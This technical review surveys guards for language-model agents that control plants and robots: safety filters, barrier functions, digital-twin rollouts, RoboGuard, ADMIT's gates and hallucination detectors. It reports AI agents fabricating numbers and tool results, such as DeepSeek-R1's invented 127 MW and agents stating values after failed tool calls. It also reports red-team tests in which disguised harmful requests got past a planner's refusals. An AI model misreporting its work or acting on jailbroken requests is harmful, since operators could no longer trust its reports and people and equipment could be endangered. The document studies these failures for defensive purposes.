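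Commands that are each safe on their own can still cause harm in combination. If a building's heating setpoint may be 20 to 24 °C and its cooling setpoint 22 to 26 °C, then heating to 24 °C and cooling to 22 °C are both allowed, but the two systems will work against each other. *ThermoLLM* (2026), a simulated building controller, requires the heating setpoint to stay below the cooling setpoint. Du and colleagues suggest giving the agent one tool for a whole operation, such as taking an image, instead of separate commands for the motor, shutter and detector. The tool's developer can then set a safe sequence in advance.

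Neither remedy covers a combination that nobody anticipated. Suppose the model starts the mixer while the tank is half full, then opens a drain valve. Both commands pass their checks, but a few minutes later the mixer is running in an empty tank. The guard would have to predict how the level will fall to block the drain command.

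## Predicting the physical effect before acting

A guard could catch the drain command in the mixer example with simple arithmetic. If the half-full tank loses 5 percentage points a minute, it falls to the mixer's 20% minimum after six minutes, so the guard can keep the valve shut while the mixer runs. The guard needs a model of the machine, which may be one formula, a full simulation, or a set of scores that software has learned from experience.

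### From stopping distance to a safe speed

The stopping-distance rule in Or's warehouse example is one such formula. At 1.2 m/s the robot needs 0.95 m of clear floor, but it can rely on only 0.8 m. A guard that can only block would leave the robot standing in the aisle. A guard that can also modify commands adds up the reaction distance, the braking distance and the 0.2 m margin, sets the total to 0.8 m and solves for the speed *v*:

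0.25·v + v²/3.2 + 0.2 = 0.8

The answer is about 1.04 m/s. At that speed the robot still does its job and arrives slightly later.

The 0.8 m already allows for sensor error. If a scanner measures 1.0 m and may be wrong by 0.2 m, the guard should use 0.8 m. Other quantities, such as braking, are also uncertain. If dust on the floor cut the braking from 1.6 to 1.2 m/s², the robot would need 0.91 m to stop from 1.04 m/s, so the modified command would also fail.

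Or gives a general test for this. Write each limit as a number *c* that is zero or less when the command respects the limit. For the robot, *c* is the distance needed minus the distance available. The guard computes

q(u) = the largest c_k(u, s), over every limit k and every state s in the set S

where *u* is the command and *S* contains every state the machine could be in, given its sensor errors and delays. The guard authorises the command only if *q* is zero or less, which means that the command respects every limit even in the worst of those states. With both the scanner error and the dusty floor in the set, the highest speed that passes is about 0.93 m/s.

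*S* is hard to choose because it must be large enough to include the true state but small enough to avoid false blocks. If the scanner's possible error grew to 0.8 m, only the 0.2 m margin would remain and the robot could not move at all, even if the aisle were empty.

### Safety filters and barrier functions

A *safety filter* replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. In symbols, it picks the command u′ that makes

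‖u′ − u‖

as small as possible, where *u* is the proposed command, u′ must satisfy every limit in the current state, and the double bars measure how far apart two commands are. Slowing from 1.2 to 1.04 m/s is the simplest case because a speed is a single number. If the robot can also steer, the designer has to decide whether losing 0.16 m/s is a bigger change than turning by 10 degrees, and the filter's choice depends on that weighting.

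Some proposed commands have no similar alternative that a guard could usefully substitute. A standby pump can't be partly started, and a relief valve that opens halfway may not release enough pressure. As Or points out, a filter works only if the command, the state and the limits are in a form it can evaluate. An instruction such as "clear the aisle" must first be converted into a path and a speed.

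A filter that looks only at the present can also let a machine into a position from which no safe command remains. A *control barrier function* is meant to prevent this. It is a formula *h* that gives a positive number in safe states, zero at the edge of the safe region and a negative number outside it. The guard accepts a command only if

ḣ(s, u) + α(h(s)) ≥ 0

where *s* is the state, ḣ is the rate at which *h* would change under the command *u*, and α is a function that the designer chooses. It must equal zero when *h* is zero and rise as *h* rises. The safety number may therefore fall quickly when the machine is far from danger, but it has to fall more slowly as the machine gets closer, and at the edge it may not fall at all. A machine that starts inside the safe region and always meets this condition stays inside.

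For the robot, let *h* be the distance to the obstacle minus 0.2 m, and let α(h) be *k* times *h*. Driving towards the obstacle at speed *v* reduces *h* at the rate *v*, so the condition becomes

v ≤ k·h

With *k* at 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 0.6 m/s when it is 0.8 m away and up to 0.3 m/s when it is 0.5 m away, and it has to stop at 0.2 m.

This version assumes that the robot can slow down as fast as the rule requires. If the designer sets *k* to 2, the rule permits 1.2 m/s at 0.8 m, the same command that the stopping-distance check rejected. Following the rule from there would require braking at 2.4 m/s², but the robot can brake at only 1.6 m/s². A valid barrier function has to account for the braking limit, and finding one can be difficult for a complicated machine.

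### Learning to predict danger from text

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues had software learn a measure of safety by trial and error. They simulated a car moving at constant speed among obstacles, and a language model chose whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. The car can't brake, so refusing to act doesn't make it safe. Their guard, ReGuard, is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. It receives only a text description of the scene, including the distance and direction of each obstacle.

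ReGuard estimates how close the car will come to failure if it is driven as well as possible from now on:

V = the largest achievable value of [the smallest ℓ(s_t) over all future times t]

Here ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and it is negative in a collision. If the best steering would clear the next obstacle by 3 m, *V* is 3. If every choice leads to a crash, *V* is negative even if the road immediately ahead is clear.

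ReGuard gives each proposed action a similar score, which is the smaller of the margin just after the action and the best value achievable from there. It allows actions with positive scores and replaces any others with the action it scores highest. It learned these scores from what happened to the simulated car, so nobody had to label individual actions as safe or unsafe.

The researchers first let each system do all the steering:

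| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference guard with exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Guard trained on a language model's safety ratings | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came close to the reference although its only input was text. The general-purpose models received no training for the task, and newer ones might do better.

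ReGuard wrongly flagged about 1% of the actions from which a safe recovery was possible, but it missed 44% of the actions after which its own recovery driving failed. Pandya and colleagues conclude that it overestimates its ability to recover.

ReGuard then supervised three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, taking over only when it predicted failure. It had the highest success rate of all the guards tested. A comparison guard, trained to recognise actions that would cause a collision in the next step, had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it raised an alarm. Its success rate was no better than having no guard. Adding a recovery driver helped little because the alarm often came too late to steer away.

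In another test, ReGuard gave written advice to a language model that played a human driver. The driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. For a driver who followed only advice that sounded urgent, it rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard intervened at 62% of the time steps with the first driver and 72% with the second. An operator in a real control room might soon tire of that many warnings. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering choice, so the test mostly measured whether its warnings were well timed and persuasive.

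### Rollouts on a digital twin

Many process plants already have a simulation that can predict the effects of a command. A *digital twin* is a model that software keeps synchronized with the real plant, and a *rollout* is a simulated run of a proposal over a fixed time. In the tests on the simulated reactor and column, Vyas and Mercangöz gave two of their guards 30-minute rollouts. The software copies the plant's current state, including any active faults, applies the proposed commands to the copy and runs it forward. It also runs a copy with no commands so that the guard can compare the two results. The rollout leaves out events that have not happened yet, such as the end of a fault.

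One of these guards checks whether a proposed plan leads to recovery, meaning that the alarms clear and the monitored quantities return to normal for at least two minutes, without crossing a protective limit or setting off a new high-priority alarm. If no proposal achieves this, the guard ranks plans that avoid a trip above those that don't, and later trips above earlier ones. It may then pass a plan that is only better than taking no action.

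The other guard uses ADMIT, the framework that Misra and colleagues proposed. Most of ADMIT's gates check a proposal's evidence and authority. Its last gate, T4, uses the rollout and looks at how close the plant comes to its limits. For a quantity with an upper limit, such as pressure, the *normalised margin* is

m = (L − s) / (L − s_normal)

where *L* is the protective limit, *s* the predicted value and s_normal the usual value. The margin is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. For a lower limit, such as a minimum liquid level, both differences are reversed. T4 takes the smallest margin of any monitored quantity at any time during the 30 minutes. It rejects the proposal if the rollout crosses a protective limit, or if

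m_action < m_none − 0.2

where m_action and m_none are the smallest margins with and without the proposed action.

Suppose a column normally runs at 1.0 bar and trips at 1.5 bar. (The published simulation trips at 1.35 bar, but 1.5 makes the arithmetic easier.) Pressure is the quantity closest to its limit in both rollouts.

| Rollout | Peak pressure | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1.20 bar | (1.5 − 1.20) / 0.5 = 0.60 |
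| Proposed action | 1.32 bar | (1.5 − 1.32) / 0.5 = 0.36 |

T4 rejects the proposal because it would reduce the margin by 0.24, even though the pressure would stay 0.18 bar below the trip pressure. A proposal with a peak of 1.29 bar would reduce the margin by 0.18 and pass.

Such a rollout would have caught GPT-5 nano's mistake with the leaking drum. The leak began at minute 10 and the trip came at about minute 23, well within a 30-minute rollout of that command.

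T4 compares only the smallest margins, so a proposal can reduce other margins and still pass. For example, if a drum's level already has a margin of 0.6, a proposal could cut the pressure margin from 0.9 to 0.65 without being rejected. T4 also rejects a plan that delays a trip from minute 5 to minute 25, because the rollout still crosses the limit. The recovery-seeking guard could accept that plan, and the extra 20 minutes might be enough for someone to repair the fault.

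Sometimes no action passes. For each of their 20 fault scenarios, Vyas and Mercangöz searched for a single action that would keep the plant within its limits. They found none for the four in which the condenser loses its cooling, and the right response there was to escalate. They did not test combinations of actions, so a plan with several commands might still have worked.

### Testing a controller change before using it

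The model may also propose changes to the controller itself. That is riskier than changing a setpoint, because a badly tuned controller can make a machine oscillate even when every setpoint is reasonable. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to machines that pull a long sheet of film or foil over rollers, where the wrong tension between two rollers can wrinkle or tear the sheet.

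In their system, a language model studies the machine's recent performance and proposes new controller settings. A filter then tries the settings in simulation and requires all of the following:

- Every motor's torque, and the rate at which it changes, must stay within limits.
- A combined score for tracking error, overshoot and settling time must improve.
- The largest deviation from the target must stay within a tolerance even when the simulation's physical parameters are somewhat wrong.

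If any test fails, the language model has to revise its proposal.

The performance test has a weakness because its formula squares and adds an error in newtons, an overshoot in per cent and a time in seconds without scaling them. In the design simulation, the chosen controller had an error of 0.38 N, an overshoot of 16.3% and a settling time of 1.6 s, so the overshoot dominates the score. A change that doubled the tension error but cut the overshoot by one percentage point would count as an improvement. The torque test doesn't limit the tension either, so only the last test protects the sheet from harmful tension.

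The "real" machine in Li and colleagues' tests was a second simulation with different parameters, although they describe their validation as using a lab-scale system. They list hardware tests as future work. After two accepted changes, the average tension error fell from 2.36 to 1.04 N, compared with 1.62 N for a standard predictive controller. In a test with a sudden change of speed, three changes reduced the error from 1.67 to 0.29 N, compared with 1.01 N for the standard controller.

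These results show that the whole loop can improve a controller, but the filter's contribution is unclear because the paper includes no comparison without it and doesn't report how many proposals it rejected. The filter's miss rate and false-block rate are therefore unknown.

### Rules over a whole plan

Enforcing a rule such as "stay out of hazardous areas" requires working out which places in the present scene are hazardous, then checking every step of the plan against them. Simulating forces and flows doesn't help with this. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a guard that does both tasks for mobile robots.

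The designer first writes a few rules in ordinary language and lists the robot's possible actions. While the robot works, its mapping software maintains a graph of the regions it can reach and the objects it has found. A language model in the guard reads the rules and the graph, reasons through each rule and writes the result in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about the order of events. This model is separate from the one that plans, and users can't send it messages. If the map includes a construction area, the hazard rule might become

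`G(!goto(construction_area_1))`

where G means "always" and the exclamation mark means "not". Other operators express "eventually", "next" and "until". The mixer problem could become

`G(start_mixer -> (!open_drain U stop_mixer))`

which means that whenever the mixer starts, the drain must stay shut until the mixer stops.

The guard joins all the formulas with "and", and a standard program turns the result into a *state machine*, a diagram of conditions with arrows for the actions that lead from one to another. The guard follows the proposed plan through the diagram one action at a time. If the plan ends in an allowed condition, the guard leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the guard replaces it with a plan derived from the safety formulas. Ravichandran and colleagues say that the replacement keeps as much of the original as possible, but the algorithm they print returns either the whole proposal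 or the safety specification alone.

Researchers tested RoboGuard with a planner based on GPT-4o in simulated offices and outdoor areas. They tried seventy harmful requests, each in three types of environment. The requests covered seven kinds of behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into a person. The researchers also disguised the requests in various ways to get past the planner's own refusals.

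| Request | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless task, completed | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful request in plain words, unsafe plan executed | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Most effective disguise, unsafe plan executed | 92.3% | 2.3% |

The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2% when an attacker could also see the guard's rules and map. In a test on a real wheeled robot, based on 35 harmful requests, disguised requests always succeeded without the guard and never succeeded with it.

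The result for harmless tasks is weaker than it looks because there were only ten, and some, such as looking for a place to sit and counting chairs, hardly come close to breaking any of the rules. A guard that wrongly blocked a quarter of such tasks would still allow all ten about 6% of the time. A harder test would include tasks close to a boundary, such as fetching a tool from beside a construction area.

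The harmful requests were a deliberate worst case, so these rates don't show how often RoboGuard would catch an ordinary planning mistake. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the formulas, so the remaining failures came from formulas that were missing or wrong. In some cases the guard's model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. When the researchers stopped this model from reasoning step by step, the rate of unsafe plans in the office-building tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. When they also made its output more random, the rate reached 25.7%.

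Temporal logic can keep a robot away from a person, but it doesn't calculate braking distances. Ravichandran and colleagues say temporal logic may be unsuitable where a machine's dynamics are critical to safety. RoboGuard would therefore work best as the kind of decision gate that Kim and colleagues proposed, with a speed and distance filter below it.

### Errors in the model and the starting state

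A small modelling error can reverse a verdict. In the pressure example, suppose the twin underestimates every rise in pressure by 20%. It would predict peaks of 1.16 bar without the action and 1.256 bar with it, giving margins of 0.68 and about 0.49. The loss would be 0.19, so T4 would pass the proposal it should have rejected.

The rollout tests on the column could not reveal such errors because the twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant. Li and colleagues did build errors into their model, up to 50% by their own count. Their controller, tuned to an average error of 0.38 N in the design simulation, had an error of 2.36 N on the stand-in for the real machine. The two test conditions may not match exactly, but a sixfold gap is a reason for caution about any guard that relies on such a simulation.

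Repeating the rollout with different parameters, as the robustness test in the roll-to-roll filter does, is a sensible precaution, but it protects only against errors of the size and kind that the designer includes. For example, rerunning a simulation with a better friction value can correct a wrong one, but changing the parameters can't account for a leak that the simulation doesn't include.

Even a perfect model gives a wrong prediction if it starts from the wrong state. The faulty reactor sensor reads 1.2 bar too low, so if the true pressure is 3.9 bar, a twin that uses this reading starts at 2.7 bar. It would predict that a proposed action that adds 0.3 bar would bring the pressure to its normal 3.0 bar, but the reactor would pass the 4.0 bar at which an interlock stops the heating. Vyas and Mercangöz avoided this problem by giving the twin the true state, which is impossible in a real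 plant.

The other methods have the same weakness. In an example from Or, a robot plans a shortcut using an old map that doesn't show a pallet. The instruction is harmless, and the controller accepts the speed because the map shows a clear aisle. A stopping-distance check or barrier function that used this map would also accept the speed. Widening the set *S* helps when a scanner is known to be off by 0.2 m, but not when there is an object nobody expects. ReGuard would have the same problem if its text description gave the wrong distance to an obstacle.

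RoboGuard can protect only the people and places on its map. In one test on the real robot, the map was empty at first, so RoboGuard set no restrictions and let the robot explore. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard added a rule against driving towards them. This works if the robot detects the person in time, and it needs some other safeguard until it does.

### What lies beyond the horizon

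A 30-minute rollout does not cover anything that happens later. In the hydrogen-vent scenario, the unguarded agent's changes led to a trip only at about 237 minutes, hours after a rollout of any of its early decisions would have ended.

T4 can also miss gradual drift. Each rollout starts from the current state, so earlier losses of margin become part of the new baseline. Suppose a plant has a margin of 0.9 and would keep it if left alone. Five proposals that each reduce the margin by 0.15 would all pass, leaving a margin of 0.15. Joo and Kim's dry-room plant prevents the same problem for setpoints by limiting their cumulative change. A guard could limit cumulative margin loss in the same way if it kept the original baseline.

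A longer rollout would catch more unsafe proposals, but it takes longer to compute and gives modelling errors more time to grow. It may also increase false blocks, because the rollout assumes that a present fault will last throughout. If the fault is about to end, the guard may reject a proposal that would have been fine.

A stopping-distance check avoids the problem because its prediction ends when the robot is at rest. A barrier function has no fixed horizon, provided that its condition holds at every moment and there is always a command that satisfies it. ReGuard's prediction also has no fixed end, but its training gives less weight to distant events. The researchers needed this weighting for the calculation to converge, but it may cause ReGuard to underestimate a danger many steps away.

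### Computing time

The stopping-distance formula takes a tiny fraction of a control cycle to evaluate. A barrier function is also quick to check once someone has derived it, so both methods can run on every command. A simulated rollout is far slower. With GPT-5 nano as the agent, Vyas and Mercangöz measured a mean of 8 seconds per decision with only the executability check and 118 seconds with the recovery-seeking twin. Across the 20 scenarios, simulation took about 117 of the 147 minutes spent on decisions with the twin.

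With no agent, a failed reflux pump stops the simulated plant about seven minutes after the fault. The slowest configuration, Mistral 7B with the recovery-seeking twin, took 405 seconds per decision, almost all of that time. Slow language-model calls on the researchers' own hardware caused part of the delay. The delay did no harm in the tests only because the simulated clock was paused.

Each RoboGuard check requires one language-model call of about 4,300 tokens (word fragments), which is reasonable for reviewing a plan but too slow for adjusting a motor. The roll-to-roll filter has more time because the line can keep running on its old controller settings while the simulation runs, as long as those settings are still safe.

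Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, recommend giving a digital twin only as much detail as the decision requires. A simpler twin runs faster but usually has more modelling error, so an engineer has to decide how much accuracy the available time allows. Their framework, tested on a simulated mixing unit and a simulated reactor, limits the time spent searching for an acceptable plan. If it finds none in time, a separate safety system takes control.

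## Checking the model's claims against records

A proposal based on an invented reading can pass simulation, because simulation does not test the reasons the model gives for the proposal. A *grounding check* is a hallucination detector that requires each claim in a proposal to match a trusted record outside the model's control.

### From a sentence to a lookup

Suppose the model writes that the bottom temperature was 347 K at 10:05, that procedure 12 allows an increase to 356 K, and that a simulation of the change raised no alarm. The guard splits this into separate claims and looks up each one. The entries below are invented.

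| Claim | Where the guard looks | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| The bottom-temperature loop exists | List of control loops | A match |
| The temperature was 347 K at 10:05 | Log of plant data | 352 K at 10:05 |
| Procedure 12 allows the change | Current procedures | Procedure 12 covers start-up only |
| A simulation raised no alarm | Log of tool calls | No simulation ran |

Any one of the three mismatches is enough to reject the proposal.

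The model's claims are hard to find when it writes ordinary prose. A search for numbers followed by "K" will find 347 K but miss "a few degrees under 350". It is safer to make the model put each claim and its source in separate fields. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) recommends this because a model can fabricate a citation in its text as easily as a number.

A number also needs more than a value. *NumTrace* (2026), a method for auditing reports by financial software agents, records where each number came from, what it refers to, its period and unit, and any formula behind it. A plant version would store the tag, time, unit and formula. The guard converts units before it compares values, so 352 K matches 78.85 °C. It then accepts a reading only if

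|v_claimed − v_logged| ≤ tolerance, and the reading's age ≤ the age limit

With a tolerance of 0.5 K and an age limit of two minutes, a claim of 351.8 K would pass, but an exact quotation of an hour-old reading would fail. If the model claims that the temperature fell by 3 K in ten minutes, the guard itself calculates the difference between the two logged readings.

Claims about tools, the programs that a model can call, need to be checked against both the tool registry and the logs. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) checks the tool's name and inputs against the registry that the agent software already keeps, so a call to an invented tool fails before anything runs. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) counts an answer as fabricated if it reports a tool's result but the logs contain no tool output. The rule exempts refusals and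 statements of intent, such as "I will run a simulation".

That rule doesn't cover a tool that ran and returned something useless. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents stated a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure. Adding a sentence that named a failure state to the prompt reduced dishonest answers about tenfold. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) traces the problem to when an agent first accepts faulty data, before any retry. Guards should therefore check tool outputs as they arrive, and the log should mark a failed call as failed instead of storing an empty result. Both papers studied general software agents, so the rates may differ for agents that control equipment.

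Some companies already use this kind of check for maintenance advice. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026) describes a deployed system whose rules suppress conclusions that the maintenance and operating data don't support. The evidence for its reliability comes from case studies. The system advises people and does not operate the equipment itself.

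### Grid-Mind and the invented 127 MW

*Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an agent that assesses requests to connect generators and large loads to a power grid. It runs simulations and recommends approval or rejection, but it doesn't operate the grid. During development, the agent had to find the maximum load at bus 14 of a standard 118-bus test grid. A bus is a point where lines, generators and loads meet. The agent's language model, DeepSeek-R1, answered about 127 MW without running the calculation. This was about 33 times the verified limit of 3.9 MW.

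The calculation tries a load halfway through a range, runs a full assessment, and keeps the half of the range that contains the limit. By default it stops when the remaining range is narrower than 1 MW, which takes eight or nine rounds from a starting range of 0 to 500 MW. Logged assessments therefore support the 3.9 MW figure, but there are none for the 127 MW figure. "Verified" here means only that the simulator produced the number. Shamseldein has not yet compared the system's results with a utility's reference studies on large, realistic grids.

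Grid-Mind has three defences against invented numbers:

- The model's instructions forbid specific values for parts of the grid unless they come from a simulation in the current conversation or a published standard.
- A program reads each question before the model does. If the question asks for the capacity of a particular bus, or for the bus with the most capacity, the program runs the calculation itself. It asks the user for any missing input, such as the type of connection.
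- A scanner searches the finished response for patterns such as a number followed by "MW". If it finds one, no nearby phrase marks the number as a standard value, and no suitable tool ran during that turn, it adds a warning.

The model can ignore its instructions. Shamseldein classifies only the forced calculation as impossible to bypass, and only for questions that the program recognises, so an unusually worded question could still reach the model.

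The scanner has a larger gap because it only checks whether a suitable tool ran and doesn't trace individual numbers. If the model ran a voltage calculation and then invented a capacity of 127 MW, the response would pass. The scanner can also miss a number in conversational wording, and its warning doesn't stop the response. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) sets a stricter rule that every reported number must trace back to trusted tool output. The invented 127 MW would break that rule even though the voltage calculation ran.

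A model can also report a correct number but misstate where it came from. Grid-Mind's model sometimes described simulations from earlier in the same conversation as "historical studies", which made them sound like independent evidence. A guard that compares only values would not detect this error.

The measured results give little evidence of how well the defences work. Shamseldein asked DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 eight capacity questions each, with and without the forced calculation and the scanner. Both models chose the right tool every time, and the scanner's patterns detected no invented numbers in either condition. A model that invented one answer in four would still invent none in eight questions about 10% of the time. The defences did cut DeepSeek-R1's mean response time from 94 to 28 seconds. In a broader test, DeepSeek-V3 chose the right tool, or correctly used none, in 84% of 50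 scenarios, but that figure does not measure fabrication.

The evidence is better for giving the model trusted records before it answers. In *PS-HalluBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered 40 questions about how standard test grids are connected. It got 28 right without the connection data and 39 right with it, and no correct answer became wrong. Because the model still made one error with the correct data, a guard should check its answers even when it has that data.

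### The action record in ADMIT

Unlike Grid-Mind, which checks the numbers in an answer, ADMIT checks the justification for an action. Misra and colleagues require every proposal to include an *action record*, which states the action and its parameters, the suspected fault, the evidence and its sources, the checks already performed, the model's authority and confidence, and what to do if the action goes wrong.

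To check these records, Vyas and Mercangöz built a ledger of measurements, alarms, pump states and trends for the simulated reactor and column. The ledger is hash-chained, meaning each entry carries a code that depends on the entry before it, so a later alteration is easy to detect. Four gates then apply fixed rules to the record.

| Gate | What the record must show | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
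| T0, record integrity | All required fields, with valid references | The record doesn't name the loop |
| T1, evidence | Entries from the trusted ledger, of the kind this command requires | A request to vent the reactor cites no pressure evidence |
| T2, hazard | The danger that matters for this decision | A request for more steam doesn't mention column pressure |
| T3, authority and procedure | Permission to act in the current operating mode, and the required procedural steps | A request changes a setpoint after the plant has tripped |

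The model's own diagnosis can't satisfy T1. For example, the model might write that the condenser has lost its cooling and cite that statement as its reason for cutting the feed. If the guard accepted this, any invented fault could justify an action. The record has to cite the pressure readings or alarms that led to the diagnosis. This precaution is sensible even when the model isn't inventing anything, because its diagnosis may still be wrong. GPT-5 nano ranked a true fault first in only 15 of the 20 fault scenarios.

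A record that fails any gate is ineligible, however good the rest of it is. For eligible records, Misra and colleagues calculate a score

A = 0.15·s₁ + 0.15·s₂ + 0.20·s₃ + 0.30·s₄ + 0.20·s₅

where the five terms rate evidence, hazard understanding, admissibility, predicted consequences and usefulness from 0 to 1. Suppose a guard used this score without the gates. A proposal that rested on an invented reading but was perfect in every other respect would score 0.85. A properly supported proposal with 0.8 on every term would score only 0.80, so the guard would prefer the invented one. Under ADMIT, the invented one gets no score at all. A score of zero would still place it on the same scale as eligible proposals.

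"Verify", "hold" and "escalate" can also pass the gates. If two thermometers at the bottom of the column disagree by 5 K, the correct proposal may be to verify the reading before changing the steam. If the evidence is too poor to choose a direction, holding may be correct. Escalation can be correct even when the model has identified the right action, because it may lack the authority to propose it. At ADMIT's lowest authority level, the model may only explain, recommend checks and suggest escalation. At the next level, it may also propose limited corrections for a person to approve. The same request for 356 K, with the same evidence, could therefore fail T3 at the lowest level and pass at the next.

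Because waiting has its own risks, ADMIT lets engineers define when a delay is unsafe, and its simulation gate, T4, can apply that condition.

Vyas and Mercangöz tested the gates offline with a program that submitted one deliberately inadmissible proposal in each of the 20 scenarios. The gates blocked 12. Four tried to bypass a protective function and failed T0, six requested venting or emergency cooling without the required evidence and failed T1, and two omitted procedural steps and failed T3. The other eight passed, a miss rate of 40% on this set. All 20 proposals from a reference program also passed, but that program chose its actions from those that ADMIT would admit, so the result doesn't show that false blocks are rare. The researchers caution that the test illustrates how the gates work and does not estimate their performance on arbitrary proposals.

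### A true reading from a faulty sensor

The faulty pressure sensor on the simulated reactor reads 1.2 bar too low. Suppose the true pressure is 3.0 bar, its normal value, and the model cites the sensor's reading of 1.8 bar as a reason to raise the setpoint from 3.0 to 3.2 bar. The tag, value, unit and time all match the log, and 3.2 bar is within the permitted range. But the controller would hold back the hydrogen vent until the sensor showed 3.2 bar, at a true pressure of 4.4 bar, which is above the 4.0 bar interlock.

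In one test of this sensor fault, the plant's statistical monitoring confirmed a problem within a minute because the pressure no longer fitted the other measurements. A grounding check should include such warnings among the records it uses. ADMIT requires the model to verify the measurement before it changes a setpoint. The model's statement that it has done so is another claim, so the guard should look for the result of the verification.

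### A real citation that doesn't support the action

Suppose the drum below the condenser is leaking and its contents have fallen from 30 to 25 kmol. The model correctly cites this drop and proposes lowering the level setpoint from 30 to 20 kmol. The evidence is genuine, recent and relevant to the loop, so the record could pass T1. It could also pass T2 and T3 if it names the low level as the hazard and lists the right procedure. But lowering the setpoint would drain the drum faster, and it is the same mistake GPT-5 nano made.

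*TRACER* (2026), which concerns agents that cite their tools' outputs, separates whether the cited text appears in the output from whether it supports the claim. A program can check the first by comparing text, but *TRACER*'s evaluation gives both checks to a language model, whose judgement may be less dependable on the second. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, two language-model judges had an agreement score of 0.58 when sorting agents' behaviour into categories and 0.91 when comparing answers with known correct values, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the drum, a rollout could test whether the cited text supports the claim, without a judge.

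### A sound action with incomplete paperwork

Suppose the column's reflux pump, P-201A, has failed and a working standby is available. The model correctly proposes starting the standby but cites the failed pump as "P-201", which is not in the ledger. T1 rejects the record, because a mistyped tag and an invented one both produce an empty lookup. This false block can lead to a shutdown, since the plant stops about seven minutes after this fault if nobody acts.

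Incomplete or inconsistent records caused many of ADMIT's rejections in the Vyas and Mercangöz tests. The models cited evidence that was not in the ledger, and they often omitted procedural steps or put them in the wrong order. The researchers did not measure how many of the rejected actions were sound, so the false-block rate is unknown. Correcting the records also takes time. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, took a mean of 219 seconds per decision with T0 to T3 and 66 seconds with only the executability check. On a real plant, 219 seconds would be more than half of the time available to start the standby pump.

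One remedy in the later *OperAItor* tests was to let the model correct a record without treating the unchanged commands as a new proposal. Engineers could also have software fill in whatever it can read directly, such as the loop's mode or the pump's full tag, and let the model choose evidence from a list of ledger entries. When a model learns from a rejection that a procedural step is missing, it can add the step to the form without carrying it out, so the guard should count a step only if a separate log confirms it.

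## Scoring how likely an output is fabricated

Some claims can't be checked against any record. Suppose the liquid level in the drum below the condenser is falling and the model writes that the drum is leaking. No instrument on the column detects leaks, so a grounding check can confirm the falling level but not the explanation. A statistical detector can still score how likely the explanation is to be fabricated.

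| Detector | What goes in | What comes out | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Several answers to one question | The share that agree | Several model calls |
| Semantic entropy | The same answers, grouped by meaning | A number that is zero when all agree | Those calls, plus comparisons between answers |
| Word classifier | The answer and a trusted text | A mark on each unsupported word | About a tenth of a second |
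| Internal-state probe | Numbers from inside the model | A probability for each word | Almost none |
| Second-model review | The proposal and its context | A verdict or rating | At least one model call |

Researchers usually rate these detectors by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, so it doesn't show how many errors a guard would miss at the one threshold it uses.

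### Asking the same question again

Because a language model's output is partly random, a guard can send the model the same question several times and compare the answers. The samples should mostly agree if the model's training or prompt strongly supports one answer, and they tend to vary if nothing does. The simplest score is the share of samples that match the most common answer. SelfCheckGPT, a widely used method, instead tests whether the extra samples support or contradict the original answer.

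Five extra samples run one after another would add about 40 seconds at GPT-5 nano's 8 seconds per decision. Running them in parallel shortens the delay but takes just as much computing.

Asking the model how confident it is takes less computation, but its answer is a poor guide to whether its output is fabricated. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. One dataset consists of tool calls, which resemble plant commands because each output names a tool and its inputs. On that dataset, stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.69 across four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, while one version of SelfCheckGPT scored between 0.67 and 0.79.

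### Semantic entropy

Comparing the wording of answers can make a model look more uncertain than it is. For example, "The drum is leaking" and "there is a leak in the drum" are worded differently but mean the same thing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a detector that groups answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary.

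The method first samples several answers, ten in their main tests. A language model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. Finally, the method computes

H = −Σ p log p

where *p* is the probability of each group and the sum runs over all groups. If the model's own probabilities are unavailable, *p* can simply be the share of samples in the group. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version works about as well.

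Suppose a guard asks five times why the drum level is falling. Four answers blame a leak and one blames a failed pump. Using natural logarithms,

H = −(0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50

If two answers blame a leak, two blame the pump and one blames the condenser,

H = −(0.4·ln 0.4 + 0.4·ln 0.4 + 0.2·ln 0.2) ≈ 1.05

H is 0 if all five answers match and ln 5, about 1.61, if all five differ. *HalluScan* (2026), another detector benchmark, divides H by the logarithm of the number of samples so that scores run from 0 to 1. On that scale, the two earlier examples score 0.31 and 0.66.

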